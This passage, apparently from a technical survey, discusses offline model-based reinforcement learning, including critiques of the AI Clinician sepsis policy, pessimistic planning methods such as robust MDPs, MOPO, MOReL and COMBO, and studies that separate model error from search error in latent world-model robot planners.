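Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered Jeter and colleagues within weeks. They agreed that the score for giving no treatment was meaningless, because only the healthiest patients counted towards it. They argued that the AI Clinician's score couldn't have the same cause, since its policy used more vasopressors than the doctors did. This rules out a bias towards untreated patients, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy may still have been healthier in some other way.

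They reported that doctors had given the recommended combination of doses more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. In a state of average size, 5% is about 13 records.

Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with 22.5% in the data, and an average stay of 14.51 blocks, compared with 14.42.

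This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. If the simulated patients start in the same states as the real ones, and doses and transitions follow the recorded frequencies, the expected number of visits to every state, including death and discharge, equals the recorded number. This holds even if every state groups together very different patients. In the drug example, the model would exactly reproduce the overall mortality under the doctors' decisions and still recommend the wrong treatment.

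Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four-hour blocks were coarse and that the system might have learned some wrong decisions. They called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed clinical trials.

Festor, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the AI Clinician, later tested its safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). With the help of clinical experts, they defined four dangerous choices, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data, and the AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. It made three of the four less often than the doctors did, with no significant difference on the fourth. They then retrained the system by Q-learning with a penalty of 30 for each dangerous choice, which reduced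 the number to 18,929.

Their estimates of value are harder to accept. The original policy scored 99.5 and the doctors scored 0. If survival and death still counted for 100 and −100, these scores mean that almost no patients would die under the AI Clinician and that half died under their doctors. In fact, about one in five of the Boston patients died.

Other studies examine how doctors use the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how such advice affected prescribing in 24 patient scenarios. In 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation in which some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. It points out a difficulty with any system meant to improve on current practice, which is that both its best and its worst advice will differ from what doctors would normally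 do. None of these studies used the AI Clinician's doses to treat patients.

### Planning for the worst case

When an agent can't collect more data, it can at least plan cautiously. The usual methods for fixed data are pessimistic about actions that have rarely been tried, whereas R-max is optimistic about them.

Satia and Lave had proposed planning for the least favourable probabilities in 1973. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed the theory of such robust Markov decision processes and showed that planning in them can be almost as fast as ordinary planning. Instead of one estimate, the planner has a set U(s, a) of plausible next-state distributions for each state and action, and it solves

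V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

If the true distribution lies in the set for every state and action, the plan's real value is at least the computed value, because the true probabilities can't be worse than the worst in the set. The efficient method also requires the sets to be separate, so that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. This can be too pessimistic. For example, if a faulty blood pressure monitor can make the model too optimistic about either fluids or vasopressors, but not both, separate sets still allow both errors at once.

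For example, the car owner has tried the fuel additive for two months and the other two options for 50 months each. If the highest plausible breakdown rate for each option is its estimated rate plus 1/√n, where n is the number of months it was tried, the margin is 0.71 for the additive and 0.14 for the others.

| Action | Estimated rate | Value in the model | Worst-case value | Value with penalty | True value |
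|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 90.0 | −22.8 | −100.9 | 13.2 |
| Driving on | 0.18 | 58.2 | 32.7 | 25.3 | 54.2 |
| Monthly check | 0.06 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 58.4 |

Certainty equivalence chooses the additive, but the robust planner chooses driving on, whose true value is about four times as high. The robust planner still misses the best option, the monthly check, because driving on and the monthly check have equal margins and caution does not correct the small errors in their estimated rates.

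### Penalties, early endings and lower values

Sets of probabilities are awkward to handle when the model is a neural network. Tianhe Yu and colleagues' MOPO (2020) therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward instead. It works much like MBPO, but with a fixed set of data, and it trains the policy on

reward − λ × u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the error matters. In the car example, u can be the same margin of 1/√n. A breakdown costs the owner at most 30, made up of 20 for the repair and 10 for the lost month. Discounting that by one month gives λ = 27. The penalty is 19.1 a month for the additive and 3.8 for the other two options, which leads to the values in the fifth column. The penalty also changes the choice from the additive to driving on.

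MOPO's guarantee assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere. A policy's expected total penalty, B, is then at least as large as the error in its predicted value, so its predicted value minus B lies between its true value minus 2B and its true value. The planner chooses the policy with the highest penalized value, so the chosen policy's true value is at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's B. The guarantee is strong if some good policy stays where the model is accurate, and weak otherwise.

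Rahul Kidambi and colleagues' MOReL, also from 2020, classifies a state-action pair as unknown when the networks in an ensemble disagree about it by more than a threshold, and as known otherwise. Any rollout that reaches an unknown pair ends there with a large negative reward, while the model's predictions for known pairs are used without a penalty. MOReL's guarantee assumes that this test catches every pair where the model is badly wrong. The AI Clinician's minimum of five records was a simple version of the same idea, but it used a count instead of disagreement and added no negative reward.

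COMBO, which Yu and another group of colleagues published in 2021, trains a critic on both recorded and predicted transitions, without estimating uncertainty. An added training term lowers the critic's values for state-action pairs from the model's rollouts and raises them for pairs in the data, so an action that looks good only in the model's predictions loses its advantage. If this term has enough weight, the critic is guaranteed not to overestimate the policy's value on average. The weight needed depends on the errors in the model and the data, so someone still has to judge how wrong the model might be.

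### Does the uncertainty estimate cover the real error?

All these guarantees depend on knowing something about an error that nobody can measure directly. In practice, MOPO estimates this error with the largest spread that any network in its ensemble predicts for the next state. That spread includes ordinary randomness in the outcome and is not guaranteed to exceed the model's error.

On the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's 2026 test, a penalty based on disagreement would have shrunk as the model got worse. Penalties and filters also failed on Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's simulated humanoid in 2025 while the networks shared a fault. The humanoid agent could collect new data, so its errors should have been easier to correct than those of a model trained on fixed records.

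Confounding is worse, because the usual measures of uncertainty don't detect it. In the drug example, suppose the state has 10,000 records for each option. The standard error of each death rate is below half a percentage point, but the estimate for patients without the drug is nine points too low. Every network in an ensemble would give nearly the same wrong estimate. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) explicitly allows for hidden causes in a model-free method and applies it to the Boston sepsis records. With any such method, the analyst has to decide how strong the hidden causes might be, which can't be determined from the data.

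Even a wide enough margin for error may not lead to the right treatment. If the planner allows for errors of nine percentage points in both death rates, the worst case is 34% mortality with the drug and 25% without it, so it withholds the drug. Its upper bound of 25% on mortality is correct, but giving everyone the drug would have lowered mortality to 17.5%.

The distinction between safety in the model and safety in the world also matters in robotics. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) trained a model on fixed data from a simulated robot that must avoid obstacles. The planner certifies a plan if the plan meets a learned safety condition at every step and no small change would improve it. Younger notes that the planner enforces safety in the model "rather than in the environment". In the main comparison, the planner broke the safety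 rules less often than two standard planners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What caution costs

A cautious planner can't distinguish a bad action from a good one that is rare in the data. Suppose the fuel additive were excellent, with a true breakdown rate of 2%. It would be worth 84.9, but two months of records would still give it a worst-case value of −22.8. The robust owner would drive on and lose more than a third of the achievable value. Fourteen months of records without a breakdown would change the owner's mind, but the owner will never get them because the records are fixed and the plan avoids the additive.

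The limits of hospital records matter more if better treatments lie far from current practice. Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician partly by arguing that such systems may find new or uncommon treatments. Gottesman and colleagues expect the most reliable gains from refining what doctors already do, since the effect of an untried treatment can't be learned from records. They recommend evaluating policies close to current practice, which match more patients and can offer doctors several reasonable options. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) took this approach by blending a policy learned in a neural network model with the doctors' own, and found potentially better treatment strategies. *POLAR* (2025) proposed a pessimistic model-based method for choosing sequences of treatments.

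In some fields, researchers can extend the data without putting anyone at risk. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, argue that penalizing uncertainty gives up any improvement that lies beyond the data. Records of good driving contain few crashes, so they had weaker drivers make mistakes in a simulator and had an expert driving program label the right action at each moment. The planner trained on these data, and later on its own driving, completed more routes in the CARLA simulator than the methods they compared it with. Sepsis researchers can't do this because, as Festor and colleagues point out, no simulator of the disease is good enough.

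Researchers can run a clinical trial, in which doctors assign the treatment at random and watch the patients closely. Random assignment removes the confounding and produces records of treatments that doctors rarely choose. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues cite a 2019 randomised trial in which patients who received vasopressors earlier than usual had better control of shock. That agrees with the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but the trial didn't test the doses the system recommended, and better control of shock doesn't guarantee that more patients survive.

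## Robot tasks planned in a latent model: separating model failures from planner failures

Unlike the sepsis planner, a robot that plans with a model learned from recordings sees the result of each action and can change its plan. Researchers can also test it safely and count its failures. But they can't tell from a failure alone whether the model predicted the wrong outcome or the planner missed a plan that the model would have rated highly. Studies from late 2026 separate these causes, and on three popular benchmarks the planner caused more than half of the failures.

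### How a latent planner chooses actions

Many current systems follow the design of *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which was tested on simulated tasks. An image encoder called DINOv2, already trained on a large collection of images, turns each camera image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, with 384 numbers per patch. These numbers are the latent state. The encoder is frozen, meaning further training doesn't change it. A second network, the predictor, learns from recorded trajectories to output the next latent state, given the recent ones and the robot's actions. It doesn't need rewards or have to generate images.

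The user sets a task by supplying an image of the goal. The cost of a plan is the distance between where the model predicts it will end and the goal:

cost = ‖predicted final latent state − encoding of the goal image‖²

To find a plan with a low cost, DINO-WM uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), as PETS did. In one of the benchmark tasks, it works as follows:

1. The planner draws 300 random plans of 25 actions each from normal distributions.
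2. The model predicts where each plan will end, and the planner computes the cost.
3. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest plans and changes the distributions to match their mean and spread.
4. It repeats these steps 30 times and returns the final mean as its plan.

The robot carries out some or all of the plan, takes a new image and plans again from there. This replanning is known as model predictive control.

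The most common benchmarks are Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and two navigation tasks called Wall and PointMaze. DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of 50 trials on Push-T, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze. Zhou and colleagues judged the quality of the world model by such success rates, and others have ranked models the same way.

### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to real robots. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts representations of images instead of the images themselves. The team at Meta first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements.

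The resulting model was tested on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour, over 20 trials of each task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
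| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often in the placing test than in the grasping test, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. The tests must therefore have differed in more than the skill they were named after.

Each plan was only one action long. That action took 16 seconds to choose and could move the gripper by at most about 13 cm. For picking and placing, Assran and colleagues supplied three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The robot took four actions for the first goal, ten for the second and four for the third. They explain that longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. They also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well.

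### Dividing failures between the model and the search

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model and cost. The planner must make no more predictions than the original one and replan no more often. The rest of the original planner's failure rate is search error:

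failure rate = model error + search error

Model error and search error can't be measured exactly, because nobody can try every possible planner. But if a second planner fails less often with the same model, the model didn't make the first planner's extra failures unavoidable. Model error is therefore at most the second planner's failure rate, and the first planner's search error is at least the difference between the two rates. These bounds hold whatever the reason for the improvement.

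The second planner may use only the costs that the model assigns to plans, or the gradients of those costs. It may not use a simulator or a separately trained policy, because it could then solve every task without the model and make the model error appear to be zero.

These definitions count the planner's cost function as part of the model. If the predictions were perfect but the distance between encodings were a poor measure of progress, the resulting failures would still count as model error.

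### Searching in blocks of five actions

Yin and colleagues found a better planner by examining how the models had learned. Each step of the predictor covers a block of five actions. In the Push-T recordings, neighbouring actions had a correlation of 0.87, and 79% of the variation in actions was between blocks rather than within them. However, the planner published with the model sampled all five actions in a block independently.

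Independent actions mostly cancel out. If each action is equally likely to push left or right, all five actions in a block push right only once in 32 blocks. If a single action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five independent actions has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.89 for the block averages in the recordings. The planner's first random plans reached 0.89 in a given direction of movement less than 5% of the time, so they rarely included the sustained pushes found in the recordings.

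The new version draws one action for each block and repeats it five times. On Push-T, this reduces a plan from 50 numbers to ten. Everything else stays the same, including the number of predictions. Yin and colleagues tested it on DINO-WM, its successor DDP-WM, which has a different predictor, and models from the JEPA-WMs project.

| Model | Episodes | Failures, released planner | Failures, new search | Share of failures due to search |
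|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 | At least 64% |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 | At least 50% |
| JEPA-WMs | 288 | 71 | 33 | At least 54% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | At least 55% |

With 95% confidence, the search caused at least 38% of the failures. Model error caused failures in at most 5.1% of episodes, compared with a reported failure rate of 11.4%.

The true share may be higher. The new search solved 98 episodes that the released planner failed, but it also failed 24 that the released planner solved. Only 37 episodes were solved by neither. That doesn't lower the bound on model error to 37 failures, since no planner can predict which of the two searches will work.

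The gain was smaller on Push-T, where failures fell from 65 to 43, than on the navigation tasks, where they fell from 70 to 18. A Push-T episode succeeds only if both the block and the disc that pushes it end in the right place. In the JEPA-WMs episodes, failures in which only the disc was misplaced fell from 18 to 5 with the new search. There were 16 other failures with either search, so the new search did not place the block more reliably overall.

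Much of the benefit seems to come from trying larger sustained movements. When Yin and colleagues kept the blocks but shrank the initial movements to the released planner's scale, DDP-WM failed in 44 episodes, more than the original 36. When they kept independent actions but made them √5 times as large, it failed in only 14. But enlarging actions by the same factor raised failures with JEPA-WMs from 71 to 99, so larger actions don't help with every model.

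### When the better search did worse

Repeating actions can also take a plan outside the situations the model has learned about. CEM returns an average of the best plans, which is usually less extreme than the individual plans. NG, another planner for JEPA-WMs, returns the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. Repeating each action for a whole block raised NG's successes from 35 to 54 out of 96 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but lowered them from 52 to 34 on Push-T.

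Yin and colleagues examined 24 of the Push-T tasks to find out why. With held actions, 35.4% of the five-action movements in NG's plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM. The median cost of NG's plans was 0.132 according to the model, but 0.535 when measured on the states they actually reached. For CEM, the two figures were 0.075 and 0.081.

This is a case of model exploitation, but Yin and colleagues count such failures as search error if another planner avoids them with the same model. The term therefore covers two problems. The planner may overlook good plans, in which case more search may help, or it may find bad plans that the model overrates, in which case more search can make the problem worse.

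### Scoring a plan that is known to work

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish model failures from planner failures. They took tasks from recorded demonstrations, or scripted a route, so that they had a plan known to work. Whenever the planner failed, they used the same model to compute the cost of the known solution. If that cost was lower than the cost of every candidate they had recorded from the search, they called it a search failure, because the planner would have ranked the solution above those candidates if it had tried it. Otherwise they called it a scoring failure.

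| Task and model | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |

Search failures made up 84% of the Push-T failures, compared with the lower bound of 34% that Yin and colleagues found for that task, but the two figures measure different things. In a search failure, the model would have identified the solution as correct if given it, but possibly no planner could have found that solution with the same number of predictions.

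In Metaworld, where a robot arm handles objects such as doors and taps, the fault lay in the model. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost to images of the real outcomes, it gave a randomly chosen successful plan a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions of those outcomes, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

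A larger search helped only when the search was causing the failures. Searching four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

Jia and colleagues solved more new Metaworld tasks without the model than with it. For each task, they averaged the 30 demonstrations whose start and end positions matched best and had the robot execute the result, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. Letting a model choose among the same 30 demonstrations solved at most 87. However, the lookup used the robot hand's exact goal position. Without that information, averaging solved only 13.

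The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored the Push-T predictors' weights less precisely, most failures changed from search failures to scoring failures.

### What replanning repairs

Replanning gives a planner another chance to find a good plan it missed. When DINO-WM carried out a single plan without replanning, it succeeded in 80% of PointMaze trials and 74% of Wall trials. With replanning, these rates rose to 98% and 96%. On Push-T the gain was smaller, from 86% to 90%.

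In 600 navigation episodes with DINO-WM and DDP-WM reported by Yin and colleagues, the released planner had failed in 179 after its first plan but in only 33 after its third. With the new search, failures fell from 110 to six between the first and third plans. Comparing only final success rates therefore misses most of the episodes in which the first plan was inadequate.

Replanning can also compensate for a model that misjudges distance. In one test of V-JEPA 2, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the cost function was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm. If the robot replanned after each action and always covered half the remaining distance, it would be less than 1 cm from the goal after four actions. If it planned all four actions in advance, it couldn't correct the error along the way.

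### Mistakes that repeat

If the model or the cost function is wrong in the same way at every step, the planner can keep making the same mistake. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) describes a common mismatch in which the planner scores the state at the end of a plan but carries out only the first part before replanning. Suppose it plans five steps and carries out two. A plan that waits for two steps and then goes to the goal scores as well as one that goes there directly, so the robot could wait, replan and wait again without ever arriving.

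Scoring the state at the point where the robot would replan fixed this on Push-T and a two-room task. Adding up costs along the whole plan helped on a wider set of standard tasks. Both changes improved the planner's results with the same model.

Neither change was enough on a deceptive navigation task with a distant door, where moving towards the goal presumably doesn't lead to it. The best method based on a latent cost succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a planner that chose intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to move between them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Vesessook and Yang conclude that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable. But retrieving the nearest example from the recordings also worked well, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the model predicts accurately.

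The planning horizon can cause a similar problem. Metaworld's official test sets a goal 100 actions ahead, but the planners that Jia and colleagues tested looked only about 30 ahead. None of their plans could reach the goal, so the distance between a plan's end and the goal was a poor guide to which plan was best. V-JEPA 2 avoided this problem because a person had divided up the task using the three goal images.

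### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Replanning comes too late if the first action can end the task. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, give the example of a path across thin ice. Crossing takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and is stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. The expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, while a detour takes 20.

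A planner using a model that predicts a single outcome tends to choose the route across the ice. The model is trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts an average of crossing and falling in, which may look like neither. Scoring plans by distance to the goal adds to the problem, because an agent that has fallen in near the goal scores better than one that is safely following the detour.

Chowdhury and colleagues kept the model but added a network that generates eight possible outcomes for each plan. They also replaced the usual distance with a learned estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. The estimate depends on direction, so it can be short for falling into a hazard and very long for getting out. On four navigation and reaching tasks, the complete method succeeded 91.4% of the time, versus 55.4% for a planner with one predicted outcome and the usual distance. When they removed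 the hazards, a planner with one predicted outcome solved at least 99.5% of the test tasks, so irreversible outcomes caused nearly all of its failures.

More search did not make up for predicting only one outcome. A planner that did so but used the new time estimate improved by ten points on one of the four tasks, and hardly at all on the other three, when it considered 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans.

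Across all nine tasks, average success rose from 45.4% with the published planner to 66.8% with the new one. But the new planner did worse when the agent had to push a block around a pit. It succeeded 13.5% of the time, while the published planner, which pushed straight across, succeeded 37.5% of the time. Training the outcome generator also relied on the simulator's record of the agent's position to find the rare moments of danger, and a real robot's recordings might not include that position.

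### Hallucination and gaps in the data

The plans on which NG failed were outside the range of its training data, so it would be useful to know when a model is used in unfamiliar situations. Hansen and Wang (2026) studied this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* with MMBench2, a collection of 427 hours of simulated robot tasks and games. It covers 210 tasks and includes actions, rewards and working simulators. They trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

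A hallucination here is a prediction that looks convincing but departs from what would really happen. The encoder may represent the scene incorrectly, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a familiar one. The predictor may fail to account for the robot's actions. A long prediction may also include an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

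Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true outcome. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the state changes. The second measures how unstable a prediction is while the model computes it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies with different random numbers. Each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of predictions on new recordings. Those recordings didn't come from a planner searching for plans that score well, so the signals may be less reliable for the plans such a planner chooses.

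They then used various methods to collect 50 more trajectories for each of the ten new tasks, retrained the model and planned with CEM. The table compares the accuracy of the predicted images with the accuracy of repeating the last image, and a positive number means the predictions were more accurate. Planning scores run from 0 to 1.

| Extra data | Image accuracy (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
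| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by a warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data from random actions made the predicted images much more accurate but did not improve planning. The planning score dropped slightly, which could be chance, since each score is based on only three episodes per task. Hansen and Wang suggest that a task depends on a narrow set of situations, which random actions may not cover. As in the gridworld with known relevance, average accuracy was a poor guide to errors that affect decisions.

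The paper concludes that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data. Its results support this for a fairly small model in simulation, but don't show whether it also holds for much larger models or real robots.

### Reading a success rate

A success rate measures how well a model, cost function, search method and replanning schedule work together. A high rate shows that the model is good enough for that combination, but the combination may work even if the model is only slightly useful. V-JEPA 2's 80% success at placing a cup required useful predictions one action ahead, but it is not evidence that the model can predict across all 18 actions.

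Some tasks may also be easy to solve without a model. Jia and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 in a simulated kitchen, where it solved 80 of 90 tasks, but a robot that stood still solved 69.

A low success rate is harder to interpret, because a better search might raise it without any change to the model, and this affects rankings of models. DINO-WM had eight fewer failures than DDP-WM with either search, a difference small enough to be chance, while changing the search reduced each model's failures by 18. On Wall, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with DDP-WM's reduced failures from 13 to 11, while changing only the search reduced them from 13 to two.

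Yin and colleagues recommend testing each model with both searches and reporting the number of failures. Vesessook and Yang want benchmarks to specify how often the planner replans and which predicted state it scores. In V-JEPA 2's tests on real robot arms, Assran and colleagues attribute differences in results between objects partly to "sub-optimal actions". The model, the cost function or the search could have caused such actions, so we can't tell from the 15 failed attempts to grasp a box which of the three needs improving.
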